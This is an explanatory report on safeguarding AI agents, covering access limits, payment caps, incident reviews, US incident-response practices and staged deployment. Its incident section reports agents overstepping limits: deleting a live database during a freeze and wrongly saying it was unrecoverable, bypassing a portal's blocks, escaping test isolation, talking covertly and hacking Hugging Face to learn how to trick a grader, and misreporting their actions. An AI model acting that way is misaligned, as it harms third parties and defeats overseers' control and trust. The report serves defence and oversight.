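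Some irreversible actions have a reversible substitute. An agent can move a file to a holding folder instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. These substitutes often take less of people's time than approving each action, since people need to intervene only when something looks wrong. They work poorly for urgent tasks, such as a payment due this afternoon, which a one-day hold would make late.

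### What to do first

An organisation with little time should first remove the agent's access to data and actions that its task does not require, especially where mistakes would be irreversible. If the agent cannot reach a customer database, for example, later safeguards do not have to protect that database from it. The organisation should also give the agent its own account at the same time, because restricting an account borrowed from an employee would restrict the employee too. Both steps take little effort for a new agent.

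Next come hard limits in the systems that carry out the agent's requests. The invoice firm would ask its bank to accept only approved accounts and to cap both the size of each payment and the daily total. If the limits hold, the most it can lose through these payments is

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent

If a firm caps an agent's payments at £10,000 a day and takes two days to notice an attack, it can lose at most £20,000, however clever the attacker is. The firm can work this out without knowing the attack success rate.

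Protected logs and backups should come next, along with recovery drills like those in a pilot. Checking the payment log daily might reduce the two days in the formula to one, which would halve the maximum loss.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* proposes a similar start: a separate identity for each agent, authority that matches its task, and automatic enforcement. Backups are not among its three main controls, but they belong near the top of the list because the other controls may have gaps and because a company needs backups to recover from ordinary accidents anyway.

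The firm should then separate the part of the agent that reads outside text from the part that acts. For a new agent, it should decide this before building, since redesigning a working system costs more. It can require human approval for the few serious actions that remain. Filters and checking models come after that because their benefit is the hardest to verify. The firm may as well switch on any that its vendor already includes, though.

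Which safeguards should come first depends partly on the agent's job. A programming agent runs commands that nobody can list in advance, so a sandbox with no valuable credentials inside should come before detailed permissions. An agent that answers customers may never handle payments, but it can't take back a message once it is sent. Its owner might do best to let it send standard replies that contain no private information and only draft everything else.

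## What have incidents shown about the guidance?

The order of safeguards above rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody has measured how well each one works. Another check is to compare what went wrong in incidents with what the six cyber agencies recommended. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail for this. For each, this section describes what the agent could reach, what happened, whether anyone could undo it, how long people took to notice, and which safeguard was absent or failed.

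### Five failures

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing, but it deleted the live database, including records on about 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered the records with Replit's rollback function. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, which still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

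A month later, thieves exploited an agent's access without fooling the agent. Drift, a sales chat agent from the company Salesloft, was connected to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. It used access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password. Kovalsky recounts that the thieves stole these tokens, copied data from more than 700 organisations and searched it for more credentials. The tokens gave broad access that organisations rarely reviewed. Google's threat researchers dated the copying to between 8 and 18 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, after the data had been taken.

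Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the thieves had taken the tokens from Drift's own cloud systems, although Kovalsky writes that nobody had to breach Drift itself. Drift's customers could hardly have prevented the theft, but tokens with narrower permissions would have exposed less of their data.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test. When an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in August, during a review of its models' behaviour.

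OpenAI had begun that review because of the much more serious break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test in which some tasks may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They copied some private data and obtained credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform.

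METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating. In their written reasoning, the most common motive for the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. OpenAI adds that its version of the program did not make the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

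OpenAI had early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

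In the fifth case, an AI assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. The removal affected someone who had never agreed to any risk, in a task that sounds like the low-risk work the agencies recommend starting with. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human review particularly where an agent's actions may affect other users.

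| Event | What the agent could reach | Could people undo it? | Time to detection | Safeguard absent or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletes a database, July 2025 | Live data | Yes, with a rollback | Short | Separation of live data; approval before deletion |
| Thieves use Drift's tokens, August 2025 | Customers' Salesforce records | Access yes, copied data no | Up to 12 days | Narrow permissions; protection of the tokens |
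| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, June 2026 | The internet, and through it a weak portal | No, but the data was not sensitive | About two months | Stopping when refused; monitoring |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | An isolated environment with unknown flaws | Partly; copied data no | Days for Hugging Face, about a week for OpenAI | Isolation failed; monitoring was not running |
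| Assistant books gym classes, August 2026 | A booking system that accepted its changes | Not by the agent | Unknown | Approval of actions affecting others; checks by the booking system |

### How far the cases support the advice

The joint guidance covers nearly everything in the last column. This supports the guidance less than it seems to, because almost any failure would match at least one of its 108 recommendations. The agencies also published it after the Replit and Drift cases, so they could have written it with such failures in mind.

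At Replit, an instruction to the model failed and a backup worked, which fits the argument for putting limits and backups outside the model. At Hugging Face, however, the barrier outside the model failed. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. A firm whose agent is good at hacking therefore cannot assume that a barrier will hold just because it passed tests.

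OpenAI had also switched off or left out safeguards that its customers' versions have. In a test after the incident, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Safeguards that depend on the model can therefore be valuable, but they do not replace barriers. If one run in ten would otherwise lead to an attack, a 100-fold reduction still leaves an attack in about one run in 1,000.

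Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* draws a similar lesson from the company's own incidents. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments, but it also needed clear limits in the instructions, checks that the environments were sealed, and monitoring that could intervene.

### What the laboratories disclosed

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with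 several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google disclosed this in September, when it was one of the few major laboratories that had not reported a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says the model did no harm and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) also lists Meta among the developers whose models reached the internet through Irregular's tests. Several laboratories' incidents resulted from the same mistake by Irregular, so they are not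 independent evidence about the models.

Other cases did not involve Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in July in which models tried to compromise real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false police tip mentioned earlier, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, while practising tasks on randomly chosen websites. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

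Many of the affected organisations waited months to hear what had happened.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the affected party was told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 27 July for the two it could reach | At least 88 days for the earliest |
| Google's three cases | May | July | One to three months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
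| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |
| Hugging Face | From about 10 July | By 21 July, after detecting the intrusion itself | Up to about 11 days |

Most of the delay over the police tip arose because Anthropic did not notice it until 28 September. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew in August and told the government in September. OpenAI says in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected that OpenAI had sent the news to a public mailbox.

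A developer has a reason to check before warning another organisation, because a false alarm wastes that organisation's time. But an early warning, even an uncertain one, gives the organisation a chance to save its records. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. If that period applied, the Medicare notice would have arrived six days before the relevant entries began to disappear. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

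Early explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in a later assessment, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

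The later assessment also supports the agencies' warning about evaluations. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misbehaviour, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

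### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on handling such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It covers control incidents, in which an agent goes significantly beyond its explicit or implied limits without anyone telling it to. A near-miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. The Medicare and Replit cases would count as control incidents, but the Drift theft would not, because thieves used the agent's tokens and the agent took no action of its own.

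The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Limit communication between agents to intended channels |
| Detect | Monitoring; checking and protecting the monitors | Plant "canaries", which reveal an agent that has left its permitted area |
| Respond | Keeping evidence; stopping the activity | Pause similar agents as well as the one involved |
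| Recover | Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Telling affected parties, government and the public | Also tell third parties that were not the final target |

In the first stage, the agencies tell organisations to design controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Most security teams already expect this of human attackers, but here they also have to expect it of a program they are running themselves, even if nobody has attacked it. Under this assumption, if a test environment has a forgotten route to the internet, a capable enough agent can be expected to find and use it, causing an incident.

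The recovery stage addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it restarted its tests after fixing the flaws it knew about and the agents soon found others. According to National Law Review, before resuming, organisations should confirm that monitoring, shutdown and network limits work, and document the risk they are accepting. If the incident happened during training, they should also ensure that recovery does not teach the model to hide similar behaviour.

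Anthropic's experience supports the advice to attack one's own monitors. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

### Operators and victims

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices suit laboratories better than the organisations their agents harm. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, one of the main dangers for companies that use agents. The recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which an agent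 acts on other companies' systems, even though the records of those accounts are often the only evidence a victim has.

NIST and its partners say openly that they intend the practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. CISA describes the scope more narrowly in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, mentioning in particular unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The focus on laboratories is reasonable, and potential victims also benefit if the advice prevents an intrusion.

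The practices do include some help for victims. A laboratory should tell those affected by an incident, give their investigators timelines and transcripts, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. However, the practices are voluntary, so victims have no right to any of this. Leaving out prompt injection is less of a gap than it appears, because ordinary cyber security guidance already covers attacks. The criticism about accounts and tokens is harder to answer, because a laboratory cannot see everything its agent did inside someone else's system.

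Mitiga's co-founder, whose company sells security products, advises potential victims to make sure that laboratories can find the right person to notify, and to cancel an agent's tokens as well as stopping the program. The invoice firm could do the first in an hour by listing a security contact on its website and having someone read the messages. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

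### Why incidents do not give rates

A documented incident proves that a type of failure can happen and often shows how. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many agents were running, what they could reach and how many failures went unreported. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said of the July announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was real but did not establish an industry-wide pattern.

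The number of incidents is uncertain. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts from four laboratories between July and October, but puts the likely total above 80 based on laboratory reports and other documented cases. Such totals can mix very different events. For instance, the UK institute's 19 actions include one by GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI says did not work. OpenAI also says the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). It discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters had reported on it.

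A company can't use the counts from Anthropic's review to estimate how often its own agent would exceed its limits. The first search identified six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a set of runs with internet access that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would understate the risk, because most of those records came from work in which a break-in was never likely.

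Known incidents are also a biased sample. An intrusion that leaves no trace may never come to light, while one at a well-known company gets investigated. Cameron notes in *When AI crosses the line* that the Hugging Face case surfaced because the victim found it first. Many of the laboratory cases involved models with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack something, so they are a poor guide to how an agent that sorts invoices would behave. The Replit and gym cases are closer to ordinary use, but two cases are too few to generalize from.

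Failures that safeguards stop are the most likely to go unreported. If the invoice agent requests a payment to a stranger and the bank refuses it, the firm loses nothing and has no reason to tell anyone. This makes it hard to judge a safeguard from incidents alone. Suppose ten firms lose money to doctored invoices, and none had asked its bank to refuse payments to unknown accounts. If 90 per cent of all firms with such agents also lacked this limit, there would be a 35 per cent chance that all ten lacked it even if the limit were useless (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). If only half of all firms lacked it, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. The ten losses could therefore be weak or strong evidence for the limit, depending on how many firms lack it, and nobody collects that figure.

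Claims that a safeguard would have prevented an incident need similar care. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before last July's break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this behaviour, so the monitor could recognise that attack and still miss the next one.

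Reports of near-misses could correct some of the bias, and the October practices encourage laboratories to share them with NIST and the NSA. US aviation has had a confidential system for such reports since 1976, and pilots and controllers have used it to point out confusing procedures before anyone was hurt. NASA, which runs the system, warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. To estimate rates for AI agents, organisations would also have to record how many tasks their agents attempted, with what access, and how often a safeguard intervened.

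## How should a staged deployment be run?

An organisation that deploys an AI agent within limits has to decide where to set those limits and when to widen them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend doing this in stages, but leave each organisation to define the stages. Their example of a procurement agent is detailed enough to plan from.

In the example, a company lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the company reviews that access only once. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. An attacker who takes over one of the procurement agent's tools can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

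### Starting from losses instead of failure rates

A conventional risk assessment multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability, which nobody can yet measure well for an AI agent. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which does not need that probability and which engineers already use in aviation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it as a worst-case method. The analyst looks for actions that could lead to a loss in bad conditions, and then for ways to prevent those actions, without estimating how often the conditions occur.

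The analyst first lists everyone with a stake in the system, asks what they value, and restates each answer as a possible loss. The company could lose money, confidential prices, supplies it needs to keep working, or a reliable record of who approved what. Its suppliers could lose payments they are owed.

The next step is to name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes. For example, an attacker's control of a tool can lead to the hazard "the company pays an account that no employee has approved." A company that starts from the attacker will probably just check its tools more carefully. A rule that prevents the unapproved payment works whether the cause is an attacker, a doctored invoice, a stolen key or the agent's own mistake.

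The analyst then draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Finance managers control the agent through its permissions, and the agent controls payments through its requests. In the agencies' example, the managers see only logs that look normal, so they have no reason to step in. They need a source of information that the agent cannot influence, such as bank statements that an employee compares with purchase orders.

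An action can be unsafe in four ways: it is not taken when needed, taken when it does harm, taken at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Whether it is unsafe depends on the circumstances, since paying suppliers is the agent's job and becomes unsafe only if, say, the goods have not arrived. The list of unsafe actions should include people's actions as well as the agent's. Each one is then rewritten as a constraint, usually by reversing it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for this, such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E".

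| Unsafe action | Possible loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a payment to an account outside the supplier file | Money | The bank refuses such accounts, and the agent cannot edit the file |
| The agent changes a contract that both sides have agreed | Money, supplies | The contract system accepts a change only after a named person approves the exact wording |
| Staff leave the agent running after its payments stop matching purchase orders | Money, reliable records | A mismatch suspends the agent automatically, and staff investigate within one working day |

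Software outside the agent should enforce these constraints wherever possible. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents and sorts the resulting rules by whether the software blocks an action, requires it, allows it without asking, or sends it to a person for confirmation. For the procurement agent, the software could block payments to unapproved accounts, require a notice to the budget holder after each order, allow price searches, and ask a person to confirm any new contract.

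Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a mathematical model of a calendar agent, which might reveal a user's medical appointment to coworkers while moving a meeting, even if nobody attacks it. Without the rules, an automatic search quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private information. With the rules, it found none within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test checked the design rather than a working agent, and it assumed that every piece of data had the correct privacy label.

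STPA ignores probability, so it cannot show whether a constraint is worth its cost, although the company can prioritize constraints that prevent the largest losses. Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits one of them, but an analyst may still overlook some unsafe actions.

Dismissing a danger as improbable can be worse. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. Its composition later changed, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to the catalyst. The engineers who designed the next plant still treated it as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

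### Five stages for the procurement agent

The company can now give the agent access in steps. The figures below are illustrative, and another company should set its own based on what it can afford to lose. The largest possible loss is two days of payments at the daily cap, plus the estimated cost of leaking every record the agent can read.

| Stage | Access | Human role | Largest possible loss |
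|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Invented suppliers and money, with no connection to real systems | Attack the agent, including by taking over one of its tools | The cost of the test, if the isolation holds |
| 2. Read-only | Real orders and contracts for office supplies | Make every purchase and compare it with the agent's suggestion | £10,000 |
| 3. Drafts for approval | Also prepares orders and payments, up to £1,000 a day | Approve or reject each draft | £12,000 |
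| 4. Small reversible payments | Pays approved accounts up to £200 each and £2,000 a day, after a one-day hold | Check the held payments every day and cancel wrong ones | £14,000 |
| 5. Wider authority | Pays up to £2,000 each and £10,000 a day, for more kinds of goods | Handle new suppliers and all contract changes, and audit a sample of payments | £40,000 |

Most of the possible loss in stages three and four comes from a leak, which could already happen in the read-only stage. The bank can enforce a cap on payments, but nothing similar limits the cost of a leak, so the £10,000 is only an estimate. The company can reduce that cost by choosing what the agent may read, and should start with documents whose disclosure would be embarrassing at worst. The payment figures are based on someone noticing a problem within two days. If nobody works at weekends, the bank should refuse the agent's payments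 then.

The company also needs to decide what would move the agent forward or back.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Triggers for stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Other systems refuse every forbidden request, even after testers take over a tool; staff can shut the agent down within ten minutes | The agent reaches anything outside the copy |
| 2. Read-only | In 500 purchases, buyers rate at least 95% of the agent's suggestions as good as their own choices | The agent asks for records outside its area and nobody can explain why |
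| 3. Drafts for approval | Reviewers reject at least 45 of 50 planted bad drafts | Reviewers miss more than five of 50 in a later test |
| 4. Small reversible payments | For three months, every payment matches an order and a delivery; staff stop a simulated takeover within a day | A payment skips the hold, or the bank refuses more than two payments per 1,000 |
| 5. Wider authority | None, but the company repeats the earlier tests every quarter | A payment reaches the wrong account, or a day passes without a check of the bank statements |

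Suppose an attacker takes over the same tool as in the agencies' example when the agent is at stage four. The attacker can read the prices of office supplies and request payments, but the bank rejects payments to unknown accounts and the contract system rejects changes. The attacker could still pay real suppliers twice, or work with a dishonest supplier on the approved list. The caps limit those payments to £4,000 over two days, and staff can cancel any they notice during the hold.

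Under *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), human oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. At stage three, a buyer who sees only the finished order and an "approve" button cannot tell whether the agent left out the cheapest supplier, so the screen should also show which suppliers the agent considered.

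The company should assign a stage according to what the agent could do, which may be more than it is supposed to do. Burugupalli and colleagues call this "effective autonomy", meaning everything the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, keys and connections if a control failed. They rate autonomy from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for an agent that changes its own decision rules. They then multiply the rating by factors for how hard the action is to reverse, how hard it is to understand, and how serious its consequences could be.

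Suppose the agent is at stage three and should only prepare drafts, but someone has left a working payment key in its settings. If its actions are easy to understand and its consequence factor is 1.25, the scores are

as intended: 5 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 6.25

with the key: 8 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.25 = 15

The framework classes 6.25 as moderate risk and 15 as high. Burugupalli and colleagues say the factors are illustrative. The scale has only a few steps for consequences, so an agent with a £200 cap could get the same score as one with a £2,000 cap. The company could use the score to find an agent in the wrong stage, but it still needs to calculate the largest possible loss.

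### Deciding when to advance

A gate is a decision point between two stages, with conditions that the company writes down in advance. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the advice to increase autonomy only as assurance matures, but this advice does not specify how much assurance is enough. Each company has to decide for itself, using evaluations that may be wrong.

Under these conditions, the company should stop the agent after a bad test result, but it should require more than a good result before advancing the agent to the next stage. It should also confirm that its limits on the agent work when staff test them directly, and that it could withstand the next stage's largest loss if the evaluation turned out to be wrong. A clean record from the previous stage is usually too short to replace either requirement, as the statistics of clean runs showed.

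The company should write the conditions before the results arrive, because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their plans. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas recommend preparing the response to a failed assumption in advance. They also suggest having someone independent of the project's managers do the monitoring. If reviewers must catch 45 of 50 planted drafts and they catch 43, the agent stays at stage three. A manager who thinks 43 is good enough can propose a new threshold for the next test.

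Staff should rehearse shutdown at every stage, because each stage adds more to stop. At stage two, they only have to cancel the agent's access to some records. By stage four, they also have to cancel its payment credentials, find the payments on hold and decide which to release. In the agencies' example, other agents depend on the procurement agent, so stopping it could stop them too, or leave them working from old information. Staff should time each drill from the order to stop until the agent's last action. They should also practise returning to the previous version of the agent and handling a day's purchases without it.

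Near-misses, such as a payment request that the bank refuses, can reveal a problem before it causes harm. The joint guidance prioritizes reviewing cases in which a safeguard intervened or a person rejected an action. The company should track these cases as a share of requests, because their number will rise with the agent's workload. Six refusals in 3,000 requests is a lower rate (0.2 per cent) than three in 500 (0.6 per cent). Managers should not reward a low count, since staff could achieve one by not reporting cases.

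Some triggers should work automatically. The agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly, so that money doesn't keep leaving the account while people decide what to do. A person can restore the permissions later. To find out what went wrong, the agencies suggest Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA that examines the whole system, including managers' decisions, instead of looking for one faulty part.

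A named person should accept the risk that remains at each gate. For the procurement agent, this could be the finance director, who would have to explain a loss to the board. It should not be the head of the automation project, whose success depends on the agent advancing. The person accepting the risk should sign for a specific amount, such as "up to £14,000", so that they can't later claim to have approved only a general idea.

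### New models and new tools

A new model may behave differently from the one the company tested, so the company should return to the test copy whenever it changes models. A better model might find a gap in the isolation that its predecessor missed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems, includes the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". When the company adds a tool, it should also go back, at least to the stage where the tool can do little harm. For instance, a tool that edits supplier records should first produce only drafts of the changes.

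This rule greatly slows deployment because new models come out so often. If the company spends one month on each of the first two stages, two on the third and three on the fourth, the agent takes seven months to reach stage five. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a company that adopted every new version and started again each time would never get past stage three.

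The company could keep using the old model while it tests the new one in the copy, for as long as the vendor supports both. It could also save the 500 purchases from stage two and run the new model on them in an afternoon. Tests of the bank's limits remain largely valid because those limits do not depend on the model, but the company has to repeat its tests of how well the agent resists attacks and how well reviewers notice its errors. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, or the company may not know that its evidence is out of date.

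### Keeping the measures provisional

Each safeguard depends on an assumption that may be wrong now or become wrong later. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it is wrong. The procurement company's record might look like this, again with illustrative thresholds.

| Safeguard | Assumption | What would overturn it | Next review | Response |
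|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved accounts | The agent cannot change the supplier file | A test change succeeds | After every software update | Stop all payments |
| One-day hold | Someone checks the held payments | A planted wrong payment goes through | Monthly | Return to drafts |
| Approval of each draft | Reviewers notice changed details | They miss more than five of 50 planted errors | Quarterly | Send them fewer, riskier drafts |
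| Filter for hidden instructions | It catches at least half of new attacks | It catches fewer than 25 of 50 in the test copy | Quarterly | Replace or remove it |

Unchecked assumptions contributed to the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft had a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow the system even if an air traffic controller told them something different, and that airlines would train them to do so. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty. Leveson and Thomas report that the centre had been breaking this rule at night for some time, and that the airline involved had not been giving the required training. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible had not checked it.

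The company can leave some checks until an event prompts them. Leveson and Thomas call such events "signposts". The designers of the collision warning system assumed that air traffic would not exceed a certain density, so a large increase in traffic would be a signpost. For the procurement agent, signposts could include a doubling of its workload, a change of bank or the publication of a new kind of attack.

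Removing a safeguard takes as much care as adding one. Suppose the filter catches only 10 of 50 new attacks. Before removing it, the company should check whether anyone raised a payment cap because the filter was in place and, if so, lower the cap. It should remove one safeguard at a time and repeat the tests after each removal to tell which change affected the results.

A safeguard may be working even if it never intervenes. For example, a bank told to refuse an agent's payments to unapproved accounts may have refused none this year because nobody attacked the agent. The company should therefore test the limit by planting a request to pay an unapproved account. Adopting or keeping a safeguard requires less evidence if it takes little of people's time.

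The agencies ask organisations to share evaluation findings. A company that hesitates to publish its weaknesses can fix them first, or report them anonymously through an industry group. If 50 companies reported that their filters caught almost nothing, other companies could stop paying for such filters. Companies that reported only their successes would mislead others.

### How two laboratories staged their releases

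AI developers also use stages, mainly to decide who may use a model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of concerns about its hacking ability. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic gave access first to a small group of partners, then to several hundred organisations concerned with infrastructure.

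On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Behold Mythos!* explains that separate classifiers check each prompt for sensitive topics, including cyber security and biology. Anthropic warned that these safeguards were imperfect and could wrongly interfere with the model's work. Organisations with earlier approval received Mythos 5, which does not have the same extra safeguards.

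Anthropic therefore added safeguards when it widened access, and kept the less restricted version for a smaller group. The procurement company could similarly let all employees ask an agent about their orders, but let only trained buyers use the version that prepares payments. However, Fable 5's public release depended partly on classifiers, whose resistance to determined attackers is hard to validate. The early partners' experience could also reveal little about what millions of strangers would try.

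In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch the following month. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users. She also described a trade-off, because a model that is too cautious about its limits may give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that respect.

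OpenAI's decision to hold back its next Astra model applied to public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, although most of the recent incidents had occurred in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI says its requirements now slow releases.

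OpenAI also scaled back after the Hugging Face break-in. It restored a more limited way for its models to run code, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. Some work restarted under the new controls, while other work needed further changes. The procurement company could restart its agent the same way, resuming price searches first and payments only after staff understood the failure.

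### Can a company keep to its own stages?

Gates can become a formality when the same people meet every quarter, see the same conditions marked as met and approve the next stage on the planned date. If managers expect a third of reviews to fail, the chance that 12 independent reviews would all pass is 0.8 per cent, so a perfect record should make them suspect that the reviews are too lenient. The company can also test the gate by including one failed condition in the review papers and seeing whether anyone objects. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a gate can stop a product, but one refusal does not establish where the threshold lies.

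Commercial pressure can move the threshold. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a clause in OpenAI's safety framework under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer can argue that its caution achieves little if the public gets an equally dangerous model from someone else. The procurement company cannot argue this, because a rival's careless use of agents does not reduce the company's own losses.

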